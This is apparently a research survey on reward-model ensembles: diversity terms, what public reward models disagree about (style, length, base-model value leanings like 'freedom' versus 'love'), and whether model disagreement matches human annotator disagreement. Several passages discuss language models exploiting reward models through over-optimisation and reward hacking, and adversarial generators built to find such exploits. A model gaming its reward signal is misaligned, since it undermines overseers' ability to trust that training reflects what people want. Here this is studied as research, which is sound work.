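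The diversity term compares the ensemble members' weights rather than their predictions, so it needs no unlabelled target data and doesn't favour disagreement on any particular kind of answer. One member could depend on length and another on bullet points, and the term would count that as diversity.

The next table compares accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Reward model | Small model, Reddit summaries | Llama 2 7B, assistant replies |
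|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned model | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Five LoRA members | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Five LoRA members with the diversity term | 69.7% | 72.0% |

The diversity term made no difference to accuracy on summaries and added one point on replies. It had a clearer effect on uncertainty. As optimisation moved a language model further from its starting point, the ordinary LoRA ensemble's uncertainty rose steeply at first, which made it hard to tell good outputs from over-optimised ones. With the diversity term, uncertainty rose gradually throughout.

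Optimising the average score of the diverse ensemble still made summaries worse eventually. Subtracting the members' standard deviation from the score prevented this, so the members must have disagreed more on some of the outputs that exploited the reward. Zhai and colleagues used the same larger reward model to relabel the training comparisons and to judge the summaries. If that model scored long summaries higher, a preference for length would have counted as correct. Zhai and colleagues did not examine what the members disagreed about, with or without the diversity term.

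Making a model worse can also increase disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a diversity term that rewarded a language model for predicting differently from the parent model it had split from. Disagreement rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the two models' average prediction error also rose, offsetting 93% to 106% of the benefit that the added disagreement brought to their combined predictions. Combining the two still beat their average individual performance, but the diversity term added little or nothing to the result. Two models trained separately from the start, without the diversity term, disagreed more and made better joint predictions.

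DivDis encourages disagreement on unlabelled target cases, where the training labels don't determine the answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues encouraged it on the training text, where the next character is known. This difference probably matters, because a model trained their way could often differ from its parent only by being wrong. Their result is more a warning about where to apply a diversity term than evidence against all such terms. They also used only one parent at each of four small sizes.

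A gentler approach is to keep the members from converging. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, trains heads with a penalty on the squared distance between each head's weights and their random starting values. *ActiveUltraFeedback* adds a term to its loss for the same purpose. The frozen random networks that Lee and colleagues used in HyRe also keep heads from converging. In all of these methods, the differences between heads start out random and nothing steers them towards values, though some may turn out to concern values, as in HyRe.

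*RewardUQ* found that the size of the language model and the choice of starting model affected results most. It recommends starting from a language model already tuned for reward modelling. This is sensible advice for accuracy and calibration, the qualities it measured, but it could be bad advice for finding shared errors, since every head would inherit whatever the earlier reward model had learned about length and lists.

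*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a better basis for diversity among its reward models. It fits eight models so that the share preferring an answer matches the share of people who preferred it. On new prompts, the eight ranked 100 answers differently enough for the paper to call them "distinct and qualitatively different". But the evidence is rank correlations, which can't show whether two models rank answers differently because of values or because of length.

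*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) puts the diversity inside one reward model. It copies parts of a language model into eight "experts", trains them on preferences and merges them into a single network. Fu and Xue warn that individual experts may rely on superficial patterns such as length, which they hope merging will dilute. With the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model, the best version was 57.6% accurate on helpfulness comparisons, compared with 55.0% for the average of four separately seeded models. An ordinary reward model scored 44.6%, which is worse than guessing and casts doubt on how much any of these small models had learned. The method isn't designed to produce questions for people, since merging the experts removes the disagreement that could have prompted them.

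None of these experiments shows that a diversity term changed what the reward models disagree about. Researchers could test this fairly simply by using ensembles trained with and without the term to score pairs of answers that differ only in length and pairs that match in length but differ in honesty. If the term increased disagreement mainly on the length pairs, it would make the questions chosen using the ensemble worse.

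More recent work uses disagreement to train the language model instead of the reward models. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes Adv-RM, a 2025 method that trains a generator to produce answers that one reward model scores highly and another does not. The paper's own method sets two language models against each other. One learns to avoid answers on which the ensemble is easy to exploit, while the other constructs alternatives that expose those answers. This kind of search can find disagreements that a fixed set of answers would miss. But if all the reward models overrate lists to the same degree, lists create no disagreement for the search to find.

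## What separately built reward models disagree about

Developers of public reward models start from different language models and use different preference data, so their models could disagree about more things than ensemble members that differ only in random seed. One study searched for answers that public reward models scored most differently, and its published examples mostly concern detail, formatting and style. Another had reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, and found that some tended to favour words like "freedom" and others words like "love". Four reward models appear in both studies, so the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between their findings.

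### Searching for the widest disagreements

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten public reward models with up to 27 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks covering exam questions, school mathematics, programming, general instructions, common misconceptions and choosing a sensible ending for a short text. They rewrote the prompts to be harder and less likely to match anything in the reward models' training data. Five language models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, then answered each prompt.

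Reward models use different scales, so Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models A and B, they looked for the pairs of answers with the highest discrepancy:

D = | [s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)] |

s_A(y) is model A's rescaled score for answer y. If A scores the first answer 0.6 higher than the second, and B scores the second 0.2 higher than the first, D is 0.8. Ten reward models form 45 pairs, and taking the ten most disputed comparisons for each pair gave 450 comparisons.

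The language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer was better, using instructions that listed accuracy, relevance, clarity, conciseness, depth, logic and practicality. In a sample of 200 comparisons, its choice matched the majority view of three language-processing researchers 94.5% of the time, so the verdicts were not peculiar to one judge. But it gave no reasons, and its instructions did not distinguish differences in values from differences in quality.

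Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the judge on 91.6% of the disputed comparisons that involved it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although it ranks much higher on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. These comparisons include only cases where another model strongly disagreed with it, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean that it is worse than guessing in ordinary use.

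Luo and colleagues also trained a reward model further on 4,500 comparisons selected this way. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, with gains in mathematics and a loss of 5.4 points in the "focus" category. They report no run with 4,500 randomly selected comparisons, so the extra labels may have helped regardless of the selection method.

The selection rule can pick pairs on which both models prefer the same answer. If A puts an answer 0.9 ahead and B puts the same answer 0.1 ahead, D is again 0.8. The rescaling also depends on each model's most extreme scores. If one unusual answer stretches B's range tenfold, all of B's other gaps shrink to a tenth of their size, and D then mainly measures the size of A's gap.

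A simpler measure is the share of comparisons on which two models disagree. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calculated it for three reward models that each ranked ten answers to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM-13B disagreed about 10% more with Skywork's Qwen-based model than with Skywork's Llama-based one. The paper attributes such disagreements to different datasets and annotators, but the rate doesn't show whether they are about values or about nuisance features such as style and length.

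### The five published cases

Luo and colleagues describe five of their 450 comparisons in detail. The table shows how much higher each reward model scored the judge's choice than the other answer, so a negative number means the model scored the other answer higher.

| Prompt | The judge's choice | The other answer | Lead in the winning model | Lead in the losing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff? | More on the myth and on lemming biology | Rejects the same myth more briefly | 0.15 | −0.59 |
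| Write a funny, inspiring poem for Women's Day | Bold and loosely structured | Traditional and rhyming | 0.19 | −0.43 |
| Choose the best advice on an aggressive cat | Clearer layout | Same choice, denser layout | 0.07 | −0.53 |
| Describe a use of AI in healthcare | Broader, and mentions risks | Focused on one hospital department | 0.29 | −0.54 |
| What light do metals emit at different temperatures? | Friendly, with a table of colours | More formal and mathematical | 0.67 | −0.10 |

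Luo and colleagues classify the five failures under three headings. They list the lemmings, healthcare and metals cases under a preference for short answers; the lemmings, poem and metals cases under insensitivity to quality; and every case except healthcare under insensitivity to context. Because the lemmings and metals cases appear under all three headings, it is hard to tell what the models disagreed about.

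The lemming and healthcare answers differ mainly in how much they cover, the cat and metal answers differ mainly in presentation, and the choice between the poems is mainly a matter of literary taste. The cat case comes closest to a difference in nuisance features alone, since both answers give the same advice for much the same reasons. The healthcare case comes closest to a difference in values, because only the answer the judge chose mentions privacy, biased algorithms and human oversight. But that answer also covers more stages of care, so we can't tell from the scores whether mentioning the risks affected how either model scored it.

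Some of Luo and colleagues' commentary doesn't fit the evidence. They fault the shorter lemming answer for not explaining where the myth came from, but that answer names the 1958 Disney film and says its lemming scene was staged. In the cat case, they write that QRM-Gemma-2-27B favoured the answer it scored lower. They present the metals case as a failure of the Skywork model, but that model gave the two answers nearly equal scores, and most of the discrepancy came from ArmoRM's strong preference.

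The losing model belongs to the Skywork-V2 series in all five cases. When these models score the briefer answer higher, they may be giving detail too little weight, or the judge may be giving it too much. *One Bias After Another* found that some recent reward models penalise length too heavily on padded mathematics answers, but five examples are too few to show whether that happened here.

Luo and colleagues chose the examples themselves from about 1% of the comparisons. They call the examples representative but don't report how many of the 450 concern each subject. The examples establish that public reward models can disagree sharply about style and detail, but not how often the same models disagree about values.

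### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, took the opposite approach and asked about values directly. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Ten leading reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer, where a token is a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

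Two reward models from the same developer appear to disagree about what matters in life. The one built on Gemma scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

The Llama model's scores also show how fragile such a ranking can be. The model gave "freedom" 3.36, "LOVE" 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. Writing "love" in capitals raised its score by 0.97, about nine times the 0.11 gap between "freedom" and "LOVE". Capitalisation is a nuisance feature here, so a difference between two tokens' scores can reflect typography more than how the model values love and freedom.

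Word frequency is another nuisance feature. All ten models scored common words higher when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, eight did when it asked for the "greatest" and seven did when it asked for the "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this pattern. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in two, five and eight models respectively. So positivity explains most of the effect for the "best" thing but not for the "worst". Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that reward models inherit a preference for common words from the language models they are built on.

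The models also seem to share at least one serious error. Several gave very low scores to words for minority groups. Christian, Kirk and colleagues compared the models' average ranking of more than 7,000 people, things and ideas with votes on a public ranking website. "Black people" came about 203rd in the votes but about 6,591st in the models' ranking. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

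Overall agreement between the models was moderate. On that longer list, their mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, which means that two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order on average. For the original one-word question, models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to have similar rankings. Sharing a base model (the language model from which a developer trains the reward model) predicted some further similarity, but its coefficient in the combined analysis was much smaller, at 0.05 compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position. The Gemma models with 27 billion parameters also held the top positions, so these data alone couldn't cleanly separate base model from leaderboard position as explanations.

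### Agency and communion

A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the influence of the base model more directly. It used two concepts that psychologists call the "Big Two". These are agency, which concerns a person's own goals and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion, which concerns relationships with others and includes words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

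Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary of agency and communion words. Christian, Thompson and colleagues expanded its word stems into full words and used the nouns (162 according to the paper's appendix, 263 according to its main text). Six reward models built on Llama and four built on Gemma scored each noun as an answer to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in wordings such as "the greatest thing of all time" and "the most bad thing in the world". For each model and prompt, the researchers calculated the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

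When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a word's rank from the models that favoured its category would be higher than a randomly chosen rank from the other models about 61% of the time.

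These preferences are relative. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words in a Gemma model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in a Llama model. Since communion words were more common at the top even in the Llama models, it would be wrong to describe those models as valuing freedom over love in general.

On prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Llama models ranked communion words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked agency words higher. This is the best evidence that the difference concerns meaning, because a general bias toward communion words, perhaps from their frequency in the training data, would raise their scores for both questions.

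The study also tested words for five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For care, the difference between base models reversed as expected when the prompt asked for the worst thing instead of the best. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same base model gave the words higher ranks under both prompts. That looks more like a general bias toward the words than a disagreement about values, so the result for agency and communion shouldn't be extended to every moral concept in the study.

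### Tracing the difference to the base model

If reward models inherit this difference, the language models they start from should also have it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues calculated how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer with each of 82 agency and communion nouns. For positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for negative prompts. These results held for both the instruction-tuned versions and the original pretrained versions, which had not been trained on human preferences.

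The researchers then searched the shared vocabulary for the words that most distinguished the two language models, without limiting the search to the dictionary. A ratio of probabilities would have been misleading, because it can be huge for words that neither model would ever say. They weighted it by how often the models use the word:

score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

In this formula, p is the probability Gemma gives a word and q is the probability Llama gives it. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the score is about 0.35. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, Llama is a thousand times more likely to use the word, but the score is practically zero.

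For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score, making it Llama's most distinctive answer. Gemma's most distinctive answer was a double asterisk, the Markdown code for bold text, with "Love" second. So a search over all tokens found differences in values and formatting of about the same size. With the two larger Gemma models, "Love" came first and the formatting difference nearly vanished. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

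The difference between Llama and Gemma reward models can persist through training on human preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models from both on identical data with identical settings, and measured how they ranked responses to the "greatest thing" question. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the Gemma model moved towards agency and the Llama model towards communion. The gap between them narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing.

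In a separate series with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced the gap further. Roughly 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to remove most of it, though that number may not apply elsewhere. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma one, and still differed clearly from the Llama model after 106,000 pairs. Other developers' reward models, trained on more than 630,000 pairs, still had a large gap, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

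If every reward model in an ensemble starts from Llama, all of them may inherit its leaning towards agency. Adding models built on Gemma could reveal the leaning as a disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues list such inherited leanings among the biases of reward models, alongside flattery and redundant whitespace. The leaning is a bias because it didn't come from the preference data, but unlike whitespace it concerns something people care about.

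### From single words to full answers

People rarely ask an assistant for a one-word answer. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" might still give a higher score to an answer that urges someone to stay close to their family, if that answer is kinder, clearer or longer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues expect the preference to affect language models trained against these reward models, but they didn't train any to test this.

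In earlier work, Christian, Kirk and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to find short phrases with very high or low scores. The high-scoring phrases mentioned love and life, but the search covered only one reward model, which was built on Gemma. It therefore can't show that the difference between Gemma and Llama persists in longer text.

The phrases give another example of a nuisance effect. That reward model gave "LOVE", already one of its highest-scoring words, a score of 4.56 alone and 9.05 between two double asterisks. If two formatting tokens matter that much, the layout of a long answer could easily outweigh a modest preference for communion.

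*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models were much less accurate on long answers, and that accuracy varied with length in different ways for different models. This is a reason to test a preference at the lengths where developers will use the model.

Better evidence comes from reward models that score whole sentences and short stories. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, including some language models that had learned directly from preferences. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred continuations that matched gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse, so this error is also largely shared. But on racial stereotypes, seven leaned one way and seven the other. Base-model family was a better predictor than benchmark rank of how well models avoided racial and religious stereotypes,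 which supports the idea that some socially important differences come from the base model.

Reward models built on the same base model can still disagree. In another test, the sentences in each pair differed only in whether they used male or female pronouns. A Skywork model built on Llama scored the female version higher in about 27% of pairs, while ArmoRM, also built on Llama, was almost evenly split. Eurus, built on the language model Mistral, scored the female version higher in about 65%.

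Even these differences depended on the wording of the prompt. An explicit instruction to complete the text raised the Skywork figure from 27% to about 39%. In a test of everyday moral judgement, one model's accuracy rose from 39% to nearly 100% when the prompt stated the task clearly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore warn that some of the gaps between models "should not be read as differences in ethical judgment". Christian, Thompson and colleagues varied their wording, but their 54 prompts are two questions, each worded in 27 ways.

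Results from opinion surveys are similarly hard to interpret. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to survey questions on politics, science and personal life, then converted the scores to percentages and compared them with people's answers. On one survey, the closest model scored 0.93 out of 1 for matching the respondents' overall opinions, and the most distant scored 0.73.

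Part of that apparent disagreement about opinions could come from the scale of the scores. Suppose a model scores one of two answers one point higher than the other. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into a split of 73% to 27%. If another model ranks the answers identically but uses numbers ten times as large, the split becomes more than 99.99% to less than 0.01%, which would match a divided public much less closely.

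The models largely matched the same groups' opinions best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between two models across 60 demographic groups. Elle found that they matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education particularly well. So reward models may agree even on prompts about contested values, and their agreement may hide a preference for one group's views.

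### How the choice of material shapes the result

The next table compares what each kind of material could reveal.

| Material | Disagreements or errors found | What it couldn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers to mostly factual and practical prompts, selected for the largest discrepancy | Detail, layout and literary taste in the published cases | Value differences that the prompts never raise; errors that all models share |
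| Every token as an answer to "best" and "worst" questions | "Freedom" and "love"; capital letters; common words; low scores for minority groups | Preferences about length, structure or honesty in a full answer |
| Agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions | A modest difference between base models | Differences outside the dictionary |
| Sentences about gender, race, religion and occupation | Shared gender stereotypes; opposite leanings on race | Differences over other values, or over long answers |

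Which disagreements a comparison can find depends most on the prompts. Two reward models have little opportunity to disagree about family and freedom when the question is about the temperature of metals, and no opportunity to disagree about bullet points when the answer is one word naming the greatest thing ever. The permitted answers also matter. When Christian, Thompson and colleagues allowed any token, their results included asterisks as well as "love", but a test limited to agency and communion nouns could only produce results about agency and communion.

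Four reward models appear in both main studies. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and QRM-Gemma-2-27B are built on Gemma, and ArmoRM and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B are built on Llama. Luo and colleagues have ten comparisons for each pair of models, so 40 of their 450 comparisons set one of these Gemma models against one of these Llama models. None of the five published cases is among them, but anyone with the data could sort the 40 by subject and check whether a difference between freedom and love ever appears in ordinary answers.

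If it didn't, the prompts might still be the reason. A stronger test would use a question where the value is relevant, then vary the value and the nuisance feature separately in the replies. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near their parents, and two reward models score four replies. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short, favours independence | 5 | 3 |
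| Long, favours independence | 6 | 6 |
| Short, favours family | 3 | 4 |
| Long, favours family | 4 | 7 |

Model A's average score across lengths is 2 points higher for advice favoring independence than for advice favoring family, while Model B's is 1 point lower. Across both kinds of advice, a long reply raises the average score by 1 point in Model A and 3 points in Model B. The models therefore disagree about both the advice and the value of length.

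Selecting the pair with the largest discrepancy would obscure this. That pair is the short reply that favours independence and the long reply that favours family. Model A scores the short reply 1 point higher and Model B scores the long reply 4 points higher, a discrepancy of 5 points. A person who preferred the long reply might be choosing family or simply more detail. The two short replies have a discrepancy of only 3 points, but a choice between them would show which advice the person preferred.

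## Whether model disagreement matches human disagreement

If two reward models prefer different answers to a question about taking a job abroad, a developer could check whether people also disagree about which answer is better. If the models disagree on the same comparisons as people do, they would at least be responding to something that divides human readers. But people also disagree about length and layout, so a match is hard to interpret without knowing why people disagreed.

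### What people disagree about

Preference datasets usually merge several annotators' choices into one label, which hides any split among them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual judgements behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, annotators disputed 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

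The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A dispute can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
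| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the answers that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Style accounts for about half of the recorded causes of annotator disagreement in MultiPref and two-thirds of those in HelpSteer2. In one typical case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Moral disagreement is easiest to find among the refusals. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer listed some and the other said there were none. Refusals account for more than a quarter of the causes in MultiPref but about 5% in HelpSteer2,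 so the choice of prompts affects what people disagree about, just as it does for reward models.

These shares are rough estimates. Zhang and colleagues built the categories from 100 disputed pairs per dataset. When they checked the categories on 50 more, three of the researchers agreed only moderately on what caused the disputes (Cohen's κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Zhang and colleagues argue that most of these disputes reflect real differences in what people want rather than careless labelling. But a model could predict many of the disputes in HelpSteer2 from differences in the answers' length or layout alone, so matching human disagreement there would not be evidence that the model tracks moral questions.

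### How ordinary reward models score disputed pairs

A Bradley–Terry reward model should give each answer a probability close to 50% when people are evenly split. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama 3 8B, training one version on the majority's choice and another on every annotator's choice. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher.

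| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on the better answer | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Disputed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Disputed, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| Annotators agree on a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

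The models were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Training on all the labels made them less confident on all pairs, not especially on the disputed ones. When Zhang and colleagues used a small score gap to predict a dispute, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

Perhaps the pairs that divide people most are often those that differ most in style. A model that favours detail would then score the detailed necklace answer far above the short one, even though half the readers might prefer the short one.

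### Predicting a spread of scores

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that gives each answer a mean score and a standard deviation, so the difference between two answers' scores follows a bell curve. A difference within half a point of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that the probability of each verdict matches the share of annotators who gave it.

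Suppose answer A's mean is one point higher than answer B's and the two scores vary independently. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that almost nobody prefers B. If both are 1, it predicts that about 14% prefer B and another 22% call it a tie. An ordinary reward model would give only the one-point gap in both cases.

This model detected disputes with an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as an ordinary reward model. A variant that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5 reached an AUC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is better than guessing, but about a third of the time the variant would still rate a pair that annotators agreed on as more disputed than one they disagreed on.

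Zhang and colleagues did not report how well the models detected each kind of dispute, but they applied the 1-to-5 variant to WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. They ranked the prompts by how likely the answers were to receive both the lowest and the highest scores. Of the top 50 prompts, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. Such choices caused only 4% of the disputes in the model's training dataset, so the model probably picked up more than length. However, nobody collected multiple human ratings for those 50 prompts, and a ranking based on extreme scores may favour prompts that involve refusals, because a refusal can look either entirely right or useless.

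*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this approach with a model that learns a mean and standard deviation from annotators' vote shares in four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The model's bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent an audience in which most people either love or hate an answer.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its model turns random noise into a score step by step, guided by a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and answer. Repeating this process, 32 times in the main tests, gives a set of scores whose distribution can have several peaks.

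Wang and colleagues compared these scores with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. They converted the model's scores to the annotators' five-point scale and counted an output as multi-peaked if its scores fell into separate regions of the scale. The table shows how often outputs were multi-peaked.

| Annotators' ratings of the answer | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| At most one point apart | 37.6% | 37.6% |
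| At least two points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The model's scores form several peaks more often when annotators disagree, but many multi-peaked outputs are false alarms. Annotators' helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart for 43% of answers. Given that base rate, the share would rise only to about 53% among answers with multi-peaked scores.

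For helpfulness, the model's full distribution of scores was closer to the human ratings than a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, it was closer than the baseline on one measure of distance and farther on the other two.

Wang and colleagues separated helpfulness from correctness, but they didn't sort the disagreements by what they were about. The peaks could therefore reflect different preferences about length, the most common cause of disagreement in HelpSteer2. That dataset is also poorly suited to studying moral disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues found no disagreements about safety in their sample of it.

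### Comparing several models with several people

The spread in an ensemble's scores comes from differences between models, so it may behave differently from a spread that one model learns to predict. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) found that ten identically trained reward models varied more in their scores for accepted answers on RewardBench's safety prompts than on its chat prompts. But RewardBench only marks one answer per prompt as accepted and one as rejected. It doesn't record several people's votes, so this result can't show whether the models disagreed about the same cases as people.

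No published work seems to directly compare the variance of a reward-model ensemble with annotators' votes. The comparison would be fairly easy to make with the individual judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

The closest test used image classifiers, and their disagreement weakly matched people's. Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight networks from three families on two datasets in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026). In CIFAR-10H, 51 people labelled each photograph of an animal or vehicle, and in FER+, up to ten people labelled the emotion on each face. Singh and Pakrashi measured disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is zero when everyone agrees and grows as the votes spread out. The rank correlation between the models' entropy and the people's was 0.32 for the photographs and 0.42 for the faces.

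All eight models agreed on 93% of the photographs that people agreed on, but also on 78% of those that divided people. The 78% figure overstates the mismatch, because one dissenting vote out of 51 was enough to count a photograph as divided. The correlations are less sensitive to single votes.

The average uncertainty of the individual models predicted human disagreement better than the disagreement between models did, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.57. If eight models each give "sad" a slightly higher probability than any other label for an ambiguous face, counting their votes shows full agreement and hides their uncertainty. An ensemble of reward models would lose the same information if it triggered a question only when its members preferred different answers.

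Results on text are also mixed. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found a clear relationship on three datasets of subjective labels, where a single model was less confident in the majority label when fewer annotators chose that label. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) trained models to predict how widely people's ratings would vary. The models' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual variance and didn't distinguish well between moderate and strong disagreement.

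A model's predicted disagreement can correlate highly with human disagreement even when the predicted amounts are far off. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses a measure that compares p(1 − p) for people and models, where p is the probability of a positive label. Suppose that 5%, 20% and 40% of people dissent on three cases, and a model predicts 1%, 4% and 10%. The correlation is nearly perfect, but the model greatly underestimates the dissent.

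### Conflict between people and uncertainty about one person

An ensemble can split evenly because people do. Half the population might advise taking the job abroad and half might advise staying near family, and the ensemble has learned both views. It can also split evenly when everyone would give the same advice but the training data don't show which advice that is.

The law of total variance separates these possibilities. Let d be how much a randomly chosen person prefers answer A to answer B, and let θ stand for the full facts about everyone's preferences, which the developer doesn't know. Then

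Var(d) = E[ Var(d | θ) ] + Var( E[d | θ] )

The term E[Var(d | θ)] is the conflict that would remain even if the developer knew everyone's preferences. The term Var(E[d | θ]) is uncertainty about what people prefer on average. In the table, every person's preference is either +1 or −1.

| Situation | Conflict | Uncertainty | Annotators' votes | What one more answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
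| Half the people prefer each answer, and the data show this | 1 | 0 | Split | Only that person's view |
| Everyone prefers the same answer, but the data don't show which | 0 | 1 | Unanimous | Everyone's view |

The total variance is 1 in both situations, and an ensemble whose members divide evenly between +1 and −1 would look the same in both. A match between ensemble disagreement and annotator disagreement supports only the interpretation that the ensemble represents conflict between people. If everyone prefers the same answer, the ensemble disagrees about a pair on which annotators would be unanimous, yet that pair is the most useful one to ask about. A weak correlation with annotator disagreement therefore doesn't prove that an ensemble's disagreements are worthless.

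An ordinary ensemble won't necessarily disagree where people do. If people split evenly over a pair of responses, then with enough data every member should predict a probability close to 50%, so their predictions will differ little. The framework behind *RewardUQ* explicitly treats the reward as one fixed function and any split in people's choices as random noise in the labels.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the model's uncertainty by variation across an ensemble of networks and, separately, disagreement between people by variation across several annotators' ratings. The second measure requires repeated ratings of the same case, which many preference datasets don't provide.

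The ensemble of reward models in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* is meant to represent conflict by splitting in the same proportions as annotators. But anonymous vote shares don't show which preferences belong to the same person. Suppose everyone ranks two accurate answers above two inaccurate ones. The accurate answers differ only in length, the inaccurate ones differ only in whether they favour independence or family, and people split evenly on both choices. The people who prefer the longer answer could all favour independence, or they could all favour family. Two reward models could match every vote share in either case. The paper acknowledges that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares, and its goal is only to find one that fits.

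Some apparent conflict also comes from people being inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Two people with identical tastes might therefore disagree on about a quarter of clear choices and two-fifths of slight ones. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but a single vote is evidently a noisy measure of what a person wants.

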